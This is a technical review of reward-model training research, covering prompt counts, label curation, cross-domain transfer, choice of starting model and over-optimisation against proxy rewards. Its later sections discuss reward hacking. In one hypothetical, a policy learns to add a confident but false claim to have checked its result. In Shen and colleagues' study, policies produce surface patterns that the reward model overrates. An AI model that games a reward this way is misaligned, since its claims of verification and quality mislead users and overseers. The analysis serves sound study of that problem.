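Because human verdicts can be noisy, expensive and specific to whoever gave them, one option is to train a reward model on comparisons that don't need them. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, sampled two responses to a prompt from one language model and a third from a different one. Their reward model, POLAR, is given one of the first two as a reference and learns to score the other above the third, so it learns to tell whether two responses come from the same model. A second round of training on human rankings then teaches it which differences people care about. To score a new response, POLAR needs a good reference answer to the same prompt and rates how closely the response resembles that answer.

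Because such comparisons are nearly free, this method would suit an experiment on the number of prompts. Dou and colleagues studied model size and computing power instead and made sure that data was never in short supply. They trained five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens, and fitted two power laws:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

L is the loss on unseen comparisons of the same automatic kind, N is the number of parameters, and C is compute when it is spent in the best way. The fits are very good, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.991, but the exponents are tiny. Doubling the model's size lowers the loss by 2.9%, and doubling the compute lowers it by 2.3%. Over the experiment's full twentyfold range of model sizes, the loss falls from about 0.42 to 0.37. Halving the loss would take a model about 12 million times as large.

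Over a twentyfold range, a power law this shallow differs from a logarithm by less than 2% of the total fall in the loss, so the high R² does not distinguish between them. The experiment supports smooth, diminishing returns to model size and compute, but provides no evidence about prompts.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, build their comparisons from ordinary web pages about maths. They cut the text into chunks of equal length and split each chunk into a beginning and a continuation. The beginning is the prompt, its true continuation is the preferred response, and the continuations of the other chunks in the same training batch are the rejected responses. A batch of 32 chunks therefore gives 31 comparisons for each beginning, without anyone having to label the data.

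Training Llama-3.2-3B on 11 million tokens of this web text about maths raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 16.1 points on maths, 5.4 on safety, 7.4 on the remaining subjects and 7.7 overall. The gain on safety is remarkable, given that the text was about maths. However, the model presumably started low, at about 28.5% overall, since it scored 36.2% after training. Guessing gets 25% on most of the items. Each gain also seems to be taken from the highest point on its own curve during training, and picking the best point on a noisy curve overstates the improvement.

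Fan and colleagues measure their data in tokens, but all chunks have the same length, so the number of beginnings grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The batch size is fixed, so the number of comparisons per beginning also stays constant. Their learning curve therefore roughly corresponds to adding questions while keeping the number of solutions per question fixed. They describe the improvement up to 11 million tokens as steady and fit no curve to it. Neighbouring chunks often come from the same page, so there are fewer truly different prompts than chunks.

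They also varied the batch size. Since the amount of text stayed the same, this adds comparisons to each prompt without adding prompts:

| Comparisons per beginning | Gain on maths | Safety | Other subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 31 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

On maths, going from 15 comparisons to 31 helped more than going from 7 to 15. On the other subjects, going beyond 15 made little difference or did harm. A larger batch also means fewer and less noisy weight updates, so the gains can't all be attributed to more comparisons. The extra responses here are pieces of text from elsewhere, whereas extra solutions from a policy are repeated attempts at the same problem, so a reward model can probably learn more distinct things from the responses here.

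The difficulty of the comparisons seems to matter more than their number. When Fan and colleagues cut the text only at the ends of sentences, the overall gain shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8. They think this is because their procedure then discarded many chunks and filled the batches with unrelated passages, whose continuations were too easy to reject.

### From maths to code and science

The transfer from maths to safety resembles a result from the forum data. In a smaller test, *WorldPM* trained one 7B model on pairs from the whole of StackExchange and another on pairs from its maths board alone. The two scored 62.8% and 62.9% on Chatbot Arena votes, and 84.4% and 83.3% on RewardBench, the older version of the benchmark above. Some of what makes a reply good is evidently the same in maths as elsewhere, and a reward model can learn it from either.

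Labels on individual steps seem to transfer less well. Hou and colleagues compared outcome and process reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. They labelled each step in a maths solution by having a language model continue from that step several times and counting how often the model reached the right answer. For code and general chat, both kinds of reward model learned from the same outcome labels, so they differed only in their maths training.

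On MATH-500, the process reward models did better at best-of-64 at both sizes. On two tests outside maths, the results were mixed:

| Size of reward model | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | outcome model better | process model better |
| 32B | process model better | outcome model better |

Two wins each in four comparisons looks like chance. But the 9B process model failed badly on GPQA with solutions from both GLM4-9B-chat and a Llama model, so an unlucky batch of solutions is not the reason, though the failure could still be a peculiarity of one training run. Hou and colleagues conclude that process reward models need step labels for every task one cares about, and they used only outcome reward models to train their policies. Their comparison shows that better labels can raise the results on a task, but not whether they change the shape of the curve, because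 they didn't vary the number of questions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. They trained two 72-billion-parameter process reward models, one on maths problems and the other on programming problems, and used each to select solutions to programming tasks. The table shows the maths-trained reward model's lead over the code-trained one, in percentage points. Each row is a model that wrote the solutions, and each column is a programming benchmark.

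| Model writing the solutions | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +1.8 | −1.3 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +2.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | +3.6 | −3.4 | 0.0 | +1.1 |

The maths-trained model was ahead in eight of the twelve cases and behind in two, with an average lead of 0.9 points. With solutions from the 7B coder, it reached 22.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 15.6% for taking the most common answer.

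Both results could be right, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hou and colleagues compared maths step labels with outcome labels, and the training data included final labels for code in both cases. Chen and colleagues compared maths step labels with code step labels, and for code, a language model both wrote the solutions and judged their steps. If those judgements were poor, the code-trained reward model was a weak baseline, and the maths-trained one could beat it without having transferred especially well. Chen and colleagues' reward models were also at least twice as large as Hou and colleagues'. As with the forum votes, a skill may carry over to new subjects only in the larger models.

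Chen and colleagues also tracked a process reward model's accuracy on maths over about 5,000 training steps. Accuracy was flat at first, then jumped, then rose slowly. This resembles the slow start that Cobbe and colleagues saw with small numbers of questions, but Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against training steps, so the effect of new data can't be separated from that of longer training.

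### How much depends on the starting model

Every reward model in these experiments began as a language model that already had some skills. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the starting model matters by turning 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into reward models using the same HelpSteer2 data. They searched for the best learning rate for each model. At the time, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench came from Meta's Llama-3 family. Replacing a Llama-3 model with the best model of similar size, usually from the Qwen2.5 or Gemma-2 family, improved the score by 3 to 14% in relative terms.

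Earlier training made a comparable difference within one family. The plain Llama-3.1-8B, which had only learned to predict text, became a reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench. A version that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning scored 84.2. Most of the gain came from two categories:

| RewardBench category | Plain Llama-3.1-8B | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.9 | 95.3 |
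| Hard chat | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Safety | 64.7 | 84.9 |
| Reasoning | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Overall | 72.9 | 84.2 |

Further alignment training after that stage, such as learning from preferences, made the resulting reward models 3 to 5% worse.

In the older studies of human preferences, doubling the data added about 1 point of accuracy. At that rate, matching the 11-point overall gain would take eleven doublings, or about 2,000 times as much data. The tests are different, so this figure is only an illustration, but downloading a better starting model for free is more practical than buying that much data.

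Fan and colleagues' web-text experiment gave similar results. With the same recipe and 11 million tokens, a reward model built from a plain 3B Llama scored 36.2% on RewardBench 2, one from an instruction-tuned Qwen of the same size scored 46.2%, and one from the 7B Qwen scored 57.0%. They also trained 3B Llama models on human preference data. Overall accuracy improved by 6.5 points when they started from the plain model, by 10.4 when they started from the one already trained on web text, and by 13.1 when they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version.

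The starting model probably matters most when there is little preference data. HelpSteer2 has only about 7,000 comparisons, so a model trained on it has to rely heavily on what it already knows. Similarly, the forum-trained models' head start on MATH problems shrank from 7.2 points with 7,000 pairs of fine-tuning data to 3.7 with 800,000. A weaker starting model might therefore have a steeper learning curve because it has more to catch up on, and the slope measured on GLM4-9B may not apply to a better model. In the September 2026 experiment, the 4B proxy's curve seemed to bend more sharply than the 0.6B proxy's.

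Chen and colleagues built process reward models from seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that accuracy on maths rose quickly at first and then more slowly as the models grew. Gains per added parameter would shrink this way even if every doubling of the model helped equally. A good method can also let a smaller model beat a much larger one. On a benchmark of human preferences, the 7B version of POLAR beat a fine-tuned 72B model from *WorldPM* by an average of 5.8 points. The comparison favours POLAR somewhat, because its method depends on having a reference answer. Dou and colleagues also tried putting the reference into the *WorldPM* model's prompt, and reported the higher of its scores with and without it.

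The usual tests may also not show the benefit of a larger reward model. The 1.8B and 7B versions of POLAR predicted human preferences about equally well. But when Dou and colleagues used them to train Llama-3.1-8B, the policy averaged 52.7% over 20 benchmarks with the 1.8B version and 56.3% with the 7B version. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B instead, the difference was only half a point.

All this makes it hard to learn anything about data by comparing finished reward models. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes a family of reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that achieved leading results on seven benchmarks after training on 26 million preference pairs. The researchers had selected those pairs from a pool of 40 million, and based on their experiments, they attribute the results to the selection as well as the scale.

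## Does it matter which prompts are added and how well they are labelled?

In the part of their experiment that they call a test of "prompt diversity", Hou and colleagues varied the number of MATH questions but not the kinds. MATH has seven subjects and five difficulty levels, or 35 combinations. The smallest training set had 1,375 questions, an average of 39 per combination, and the full set averaged 314. If the smallest set was a random sample, the larger sets added more questions of each kind but hardly any new kinds.

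Larger samples did add variety within each subject, because a larger sample of algebra problems includes more of the rare techniques. So the experiment supports the claim that more questions from one source help on a test from the same source. It can't show whether a broader source would help more, and the answer may depend on what the reward model is for. Replacing half of the MATH questions with physics problems might make a reward model better at judging science and worse on MATH-500. One could test this by training one reward model on 1,375 questions from a single subject and another on 1,375 questions from all seven, then scoring both on several tests. For the rest of the paper, Hou and colleagues collected a broader mixture of about 40% chat, 30% maths and 30% programming, but they didn't vary the mixture.

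### A score for prompt variety

Song and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models gained more from extra responses than from extra prompts, thought this was partly because a plain count is a poor measure of variety. They proposed a diversity score for a set of prompts:

d = r · m^p

Here m is the number of prompts, and r is the number of different pairs of neighbouring tokens in them divided by the total number of pairs. For example, "what is the sum" and "what is the product" contain six pairs, of which four are different, so r is 0.67. Song and colleagues set the exponent p to 0.5, so each added prompt counts for less than the one before. Their set of 12,000 prompts has a d of 18.86, so its r must be about 0.17.

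They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B on 24 training sets, with eight sizes from 1,500 to 36,000 prompts and two, three or four responses per prompt. The scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against d. With PRO, the typical error of that line was about 0.5 points (mean squared error 0.000028), compared with about 1.1 points (0.00012) for a straight line in the number of prompts.

This linear claim is hard to reconcile with the one from 2024. Scores can't rise in a straight line with both d and the number of prompts, because d grows more and more slowly as prompts are added. With PRO and two responses per prompt, going from 1,500 prompts to 12,000 added 5.1 points, while the next 12,000 prompts added only 1.0. Every model trained for 4,000 steps, so the larger sets didn't benefit from longer training.

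The good fit is only weak evidence that variety matters. Song and colleagues built diminishing returns into the formula and describe searching for the p that gives the best straight line. They compared d only with m, so a line in √m or log m might have fitted just as well. Each larger training set also contained the smaller ones, and all of them came from one collection, so d measured little besides the number of prompts in these 24 sets.

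Their second experiment is more informative because it changes the variety of prompts and keeps the number fixed. They started with 6,000 prompts and added 6,000 more from the same collection. One version chose the new prompts at random. The other repeatedly drew two existing prompts and added the candidate whose token pairs overlapped least with theirs. This raised d from 18.86 to 19.75. Scores were higher than with random selection in five of six comparisons, and 0.25 points higher on average across all six. Doubling the random set to 24,000 prompts raised scores by 0.9 points on average, so selecting for variety gave about a quarter of that gain without extra prompts. But the score fell by 0.4 points in the sixth comparison, so the average gain could easily be noise.

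The score is also easy to fool. Rewriting an algebra exercise in unusual words raises r, although a reward model would learn the same algebra from it. (Random text would do better still.)

### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

A new prompt is of little use if its label is wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and trained their reward models on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million. Using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, they measured how reward models improved with and without curation. Curation here means checking the labels and dropping or correcting bad ones.

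Training on an additional 12 million uncurated pairs did not produce a better model than the starting one, whose seed data came from a set of about 80,000 pairs. With curation, the average benchmark score kept rising as data was added, and it rose most in the final stage, which added the most pairs. In one training run, a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion, after training on only the first 290,000 or so curated pairs, 1.8% of the curated set.

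The curation had two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled about a million in total, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each round, the team trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong, and searched the pool for more like them. In the second stage, with no human checking, the team accepted pairs whose labels matched the predictions of the best reward model so far and used language models to judge the rest. The team also tested whether labels were believable using a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs.

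An experiment on the first round gives an idea of what human checking is worth. The team added pairs to the seed data after three kinds of human check:

| What the people checking the labels had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No added pairs (seed data only) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

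In a related test, checking by language models alone, without human examples, added only 0.1 points. A quick human check was hardly better, since its gain of 0.4 points was smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points that the team had found between the three batches of pairs before the test. How carefully someone checks seems to be what matters, and a person without tools or guidance may do little better than a language model.

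The team took pairs from the 14 million it had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them to the 26 million it had kept. Its 8B reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Since reversing the labels made these pairs useful, most of their original labels were probably wrong.

The experiment doesn't isolate label quality, because searching for pairs similar to those the model got wrong also changed which prompts were in the training set. It also measures data in pairs rather than prompts. But the learning curve for uncurated pairs was practically flat, which is strong evidence against assuming that more data helps regardless of its quality.

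### Ten thousand prompts with careful ratings

A much smaller dataset had made a similar case a year earlier. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe the dataset that several of the experiments above used for fine-tuning. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. (The figure of about 7,000 pairs given earlier is lower presumably because ties can't serve as comparisons.)

At least three people rated every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. If their helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, two more people rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. After further checks, the researchers had thrown away about half the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

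Wang and colleagues then trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets. These are the results on RewardBench:

| Training data | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer (the first version) | 66.1 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

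HH-RLHF has about ten times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 but scored 15 points lower. The first HelpSteer came last. It had four responses per prompt instead of two, but only one person rated each response.

Factors other than the labels probably contributed to the difference. HelpSteer2's responses came from a wider range of models, including newer ones. Its prompts were also more varied, because the researchers sorted them into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from each. Ratings for five qualities contain more information than a verdict on which response is better. The researchers also used the same training settings for all four datasets, including a learning rate they found by a search that presumably suited HelpSteer2.

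Discarding ratings that disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining ratings are more accurate, so the agreement figure alone doesn't show that the labels are better. It also means the reward model sees fewer responses that sensible people rate differently. On RewardBench's optional older test sets, which include some of HH-RLHF's own comparisons, the model trained on HH-RLHF scored higher, at 68.8 against 66.5. As with the forum votes, a reward model is best at predicting the preferences of the people who labelled its training data.

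### A small human set that cleans a large machine set

Careful human labels are expensive, so several teams use a few of them to filter many cheap ones. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) did this for Chinese. People labelled 3,260 prompts with about five responses each, which gave 37,618 comparisons. GPT-4o labelled the larger part of the dataset, with 27,861 prompts and 332,370 comparisons.

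GPT-4o judged each pair of responses separately, and its verdicts were sometimes circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The researchers trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's verdicts. Verdicts that agree with a reward model's scores can't be circular. The table shows results for 72-billion-parameter reward models trained on different parts of the data. The CheemsBench score combines pairwise accuracy with the share of prompts whose responses the model ranks entirely correctly.

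| Labels used for training | CheemsBench (Chinese) | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 64.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o, unfiltered | 54.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 63.2 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o, filtered and balanced for length | 63.4 | 91.7 |
| Human plus the row above | 65.7 | 91.9 |

On the Chinese benchmark, the small human set beat the unfiltered machine set by 9.8 points, with about a ninth as many comparisons. Filtering the machine set closed 8.3 points of that gap. But adding the filtered machine labels to the human ones improved the result by only 1.0 point, with almost ten times as many comparisons.

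The human set has an advantage here because people also labelled the benchmark, following the same procedure. Though small, the set was enough to teach the reward model the annotators' preferences. On RewardBench, the larger set of filtered machine labels did better, probably because it covers more prompts.

Filtering helps a lot, yet Aouad and colleagues changed a third of their labels at random and still got nearly the same curve. This is because random errors mostly cancel out. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, each label is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of a clean one when the responses are close in quality. That is 64% with 10% errors and 16% with 30%. If e stays the same as the data grows, the errors have the same effect as shrinking the training set by a fixed factor, which shifts a logarithmic curve sideways without changing its shape.

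Labelling errors don't cancel out when they all favour the same kind of response. In the part of the Chinese dataset that GPT-4o labelled, the preferred responses are on average 16% longer than the rejected ones, compared with only 2% in the human-labelled part. A reward model trained on more labels like GPT-4o's learns to reward length more reliably. Balancing the number of pairs in which the longer response wins raised the score for the unfiltered machine-labelled set from 54.9 to 57.1, so length was part of the problem but not most of it.

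### Which solutions to keep

Maths labels can be wrong too, even though a computer checks the answers. If the known answer is 1/2 and a solution ends in 0.5, a checker may mark the solution wrong. In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such errors by choosing which solutions to train on.

The researchers took about 350,000 maths problems, with reference answers from GPT-4o-mini, and sampled four solutions to each problem from each of 14 language models, giving 56 solutions per problem. An existing reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, then ranked the solutions marked right and those marked wrong. The researchers drew right solutions from the 14 with the highest scores and wrong solutions from the 14 with the lowest, keeping six per problem. They dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. After some additions, the dataset contained 356,000 problems.

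A good reward model will usually give a high score to a correct solution that was marked wrong, so taking only low-scoring solutions from those marked wrong leaves out most of these errors. Dropping problems where no solution was marked correct probably also removes some whose reference answer was mistaken.

This is the opposite of the active learning that Lightman and colleagues used, which favoured wrong solutions with high scores. Both choices can make sense, because the labels were made differently. Lightman and colleagues took theirs from a large process reward model, so a convincing solution marked wrong usually was wrong. *AceMath* labels solutions by comparing final answers, and such a solution may well be right. However, its more cautious choice means that its reward model is trained on fewer subtle mistakes.

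The resulting 72B reward model reached an average best-of-8 score of 69.5% on seven sets of maths and science problems. The reward model that had ranked its training data scored 68.5%, majority voting scored 65.0%, and the highest possible score was 77.2%. These scores depend on the whole training method, including the starting model, so they don't show how much the choice of solutions contributed.

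The same test suggests that the kind of prompt also matters. The 7B version of the *AceMath* reward model scored 67.4%, while a general-purpose reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 62.8%, less than majority voting. The general-purpose model was trained on plenty of maths, but it wasn't built for maths.

### Why later prompts tend to be worth less

A real collection of prompts tends to get worse as it grows, unlike one in a controlled experiment, where later prompts are usually much like the first. Developers use the best sources first, and the later ones overlap with what they already have. Song and colleagues give this as a reason why their gains shrank as the training sets grew. Many of the remaining questions are also too easy to yield both a right and a wrong answer to compare. And it is hard to label a large collection carefully, so people provide the first labels and machines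 provide most of the later ones.

Adding low-quality prompts can make a model worse. *AceMath* fine-tuned a model to write solutions, and adding a million selected synthetic problems raised its average score from 62.5 to 64.2. Adding another 500,000 problems of lower quality, many with overlong questions, lowered the score to 63.0. That experiment trained a policy, not a reward model, but badly made questions seem unlikely to help a reward model either.

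Here is how such a decline can bend a straight line. Suppose a reward model gains exactly 1 point for every 5,000 useful prompts, where a useful prompt is one that is both new and correctly labelled. The source holds 50,000 different questions, and the developer draws from it at random, so a collection of m prompts contains about

50,000 · (1 − e^(−m/50,000))

different ones. Suppose also that the share of correct labels falls from 95% in the first batch to 80% in the last, as cheaper labelling takes over.

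| Prompts collected | New questions in the latest batch | Correct labels | Useful prompts added | Total gain | Gain if every batch were like the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% | 95% | 8,600 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 20,000 | 74% | 90% | 6,700 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 40,000 | 55% | 85% | 9,400 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 80,000 | 31% | 80% | 9,900 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

By 80,000 prompts, the gain is half of what the straight line predicts, even though each useful prompt still helps as much as the first one did. Growth over the last two doublings is almost exactly logarithmic. They add 1.9 and 2.0 points, because the useful share of a batch drops from 47% to 25% from the first to the second. Whenever the useful share halves as the collection doubles, each doubling adds the same number of useful prompts.

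This calculation is generous, because it treats a wrong label as useless rather than harmful. It also assumes that the reward model learns equally from every useful prompt, which the September 2026 experiment contradicts. In a real collection, useful prompts would become rarer and each one would teach the model less.

A developer can counteract the decline by choosing later prompts more carefully than early ones. Song and colleagues' filter is a simple way to do this. A more targeted way is to search for pairs like the ones the current reward model gets wrong. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the last and largest stage of curated data brought the biggest improvement, but about a third of the 40 million pairs had to be rejected or reversed.

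## Do the gains reach the model trained against the reward model?

A reward model with a better best-of-N score is better at choosing among answers a policy has already written. Many developers want a policy that writes better answers, and training one is a harder test of the reward model.

Training changes what the policy writes, while best-of-N only selects from it. Suppose a reward model overrates any solution that ends with a confident claim to have checked the result, and 1% of the policy's solutions end that way. A batch of 4 samples has a 4% chance of including one, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance, so best-of-N is exposed to this error only some of the time. During training, each such solution gets a high score, which makes the policy more likely to write another, and it may eventually make the claim in every answer.

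By then, the policy's answers may also be quite different from those the reward model was trained on, which would make its other scores less reliable too. Hou and colleagues tested their reward models on solutions from a Llama model partly to imitate this shift. Their test is a mild version of the problem, because nobody had trained the Llama model to raise those reward models' scores.

### How much of a high score is real?

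Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work through a simple case. (Their later work includes the Chinese dataset *CHEEMS*.) They assume that the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves. If a response scores c points above average, its gold reward is on average

c · s² / (s² + n²)

points above average, where s is the standard deviation of the gold reward and n that of the noise. The ratio of n to s also determines the proxy's pairwise accuracy a. Combining the two relationships gives the share of a proxy gain that is real, with the angle in radians:

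real share = cos²( π(1 − a) )

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If the reward model is 80% accurate, choosing responses that score 2 points higher improves true quality by about 1.3 points. More optimisation still helps in this simple case, because independent noise reduces the gain without reversing it. True quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring responses than elsewhere.

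When Wen and colleagues ran best-of-N with one gold model, true quality hardly dropped as N grew. With another gold model, it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some with about the same accuracy. So a developer can't judge from accuracy alone how hard it is safe to optimise.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy reward so far that true quality levels off or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022, using a gold reward model as the standard of true quality. As they optimised harder, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

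They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The formula for reinforcement learning is somewhat different, but the gold reward again rises and then falls.

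With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, which takes best-of-N about 1,400 samples. The gain falls to zero at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples. Best-of-N rarely goes far beyond the peak because each extra unit of divergence multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, so developers usually add a penalty for divergence.

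The best-of-4 and best-of-64 tests in the 2024 experiment correspond to divergences of only 0.6 and 3.2. A second reward model with α = 1.1 and β = 0.256 would have the same gain at best-of-64 as the one above, about 1.15, so a best-of-64 score can't distinguish between them. But at d = 4, the first would still have a gain of 0.8, while the second would be down to 0.3.

### How far should the policy move?

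A reward model trained on more data should tolerate more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. They prove that the gain depends on the smaller of the divergence budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They therefore recommend letting the budget grow with that logarithm, because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

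Under this rule, each doubling of the comparisons adds 0.69 to the allowed divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence is roughly log N − 1, so N should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. If the best N is 64 with 10,000 comparisons, it should be about 640 with 100,000. In the theorem, the gain grows with the square root of the allowed divergence, so in this example ten times as much data would increase the gain by about 31%.

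Under this rule, if the divergence budget was already the limiting factor, a reward model improved by training on more prompts won't improve the policy much until the developer raises the budget.

The theorem doesn't give a starting budget, though, because its formula includes an unknown constant for how well comparisons generalise across prompts. A developer has to find a good budget by experiment and can then adjust it as the dataset grows. The theorem also doesn't explain why quality falls. Its proxy is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, so exceeding the budget brings no further gain but does no harm on average.

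Aouad and colleagues could use the gold scores to find the best N for each proxy, but a developer without a gold model would need new human judgements to find it. The researchers didn't train a policy, and they list this among the next things to test.

### Smaller gains after training

Hou and colleagues did train policies, starting from a 9-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks covering maths, science, programming and general knowledge. They trained it against reward models of two sizes, using either PPO or GRPO, a variant that does without PPO's extra model for predicting scores. The table shows the averages after training with 4 or 16 sampled responses per prompt:

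| Method and reward model | 4 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| PPO, 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 9B | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| GRPO, 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

With PPO and four responses, the 9B reward model adds 1.6 points on average and the 32B one adds 2.8. With the 32B reward model, the policy gains 5.3 points on MATH and 4.8 on GPQA but loses 1.0 on MMLU. Going from 4 responses to 16 adds only 0.1 points with PPO and the 32B reward model.

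These gains lag well behind the best-of-N gains. Hou and colleagues compared best-of-N with policies trained on N responses per prompt, averaging over four reasoning benchmarks, and concluded that there is room to improve how the policy learns from the reward model. Some lag is expected because best-of-N gets N attempts at every test question, while the trained policy gives one answer. A fairer comparison would include the compute used to answer. For a product that answers millions of questions, a smaller gain may be preferable if it requires generating only one answer per question.

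Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found a similar limit in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their trained policies only matched the result of sampling five responses from the original model and keeping the one with the highest score.

Larger policies gained less in the 2024 experiments. Training with the 32B reward model raised the average score on three reasoning benchmarks by 4.4 points for a 9B policy but only 1.9 for a 200B policy. A stronger policy has fewer easy mistakes to correct, and those it still makes may be harder for a smaller reward model to spot. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models are part of the reason their training stops producing gains.

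### Prompts for the policy are a different matter

Training a policy also uses prompts, but they have no stored responses because the policy generates new ones as it trains. "More prompts" can therefore mean more labelled examples for the reward model or more prompts for training the policy. The "nearly linear" claim is only about labelled examples for the reward model.

Hou and colleagues also collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy. During training, its performance on most reasoning tasks, including MATH and programming, rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward kept climbing. They recommend using only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy, unlike for the reward model.

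The plateau may be due to the number of weight updates rather than the prompts themselves. At the reported batch sizes, one pass over 200,000 prompts takes about 1,560 updates, and a policy late in that pass has already moved a long way from its starting point. New prompts might still help a fresh policy. Training several policies for the same number of updates, each on a different number of prompts, would separate the two effects.

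Shen and colleagues tried a much larger expansion, adding 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million. The policy's results didn't improve. They peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

The reward model in this experiment compared the policy's response with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the policy's response higher. About 90% of the new prompts got scores above 0.5. But when the team read the responses, they found that many with high scores were worse than the references and had surface patterns that the reward model overrated. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

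The team's method, Pre-PPO, adjusts the scores of new prompts within each subject, so that a subject with generally low scores doesn't dominate the selection. It then adds only the lowest-scoring 10% to the original million prompts. The team also changed the order of training, starting with programming, where tests can run the code, then adding maths and finally everything else. Together, the two changes improved the result on one of the team's test sets by 1.1 points, compared with ordinary PPO on the original prompts.

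This suggests that the number of policy prompts matters less than whether the reward model can judge the answers to them. A low score is only a crude guide to that, though. If the reference answer to a maths problem is wrong, correct solutions get low scores, so the lowest-scoring 10% may contain unusually many of these problems.

### From more prompts to a better policy

Hou and colleagues didn't train any policies against the reward models from their data-scaling experiment, so their results don't show whether a reward model trained on 11,000 questions produces a better policy than one trained on 1,375. Training a policy against each with the same settings, ideally with several seeds, could answer this.

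An appendix experiment by Wen and colleagues comes fairly close to testing this. They divided about 105,000 comparisons into ten parts and trained ten reward models, the first on one part, the second on two, and so on. They had removed duplicate prompts, so there was probably one comparison per prompt, which would mean the number of prompts also grew tenfold. Across these ten reward models, accuracy predicted true quality after best-of-N much less well than it did across reward models of different sizes trained on the same data.

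They suspect that the ten reward models were too similar in accuracy for the comparison to work. If so, most of the accuracy came from the first tenth of the data, which fits diminishing returns. A small accuracy gain from more prompts would then be weak evidence of a better result, even for best-of-N. They did not train any policies in this experiment.

### Which tests predict the trained policy?

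If a quick test of the reward model predicted the policy's results, researchers could measure the effect of more prompts without training a policy each time. Scores on Malik and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* closely track best-of-N results. The team also used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on *RewardBench 2* produced policies with similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preferences.

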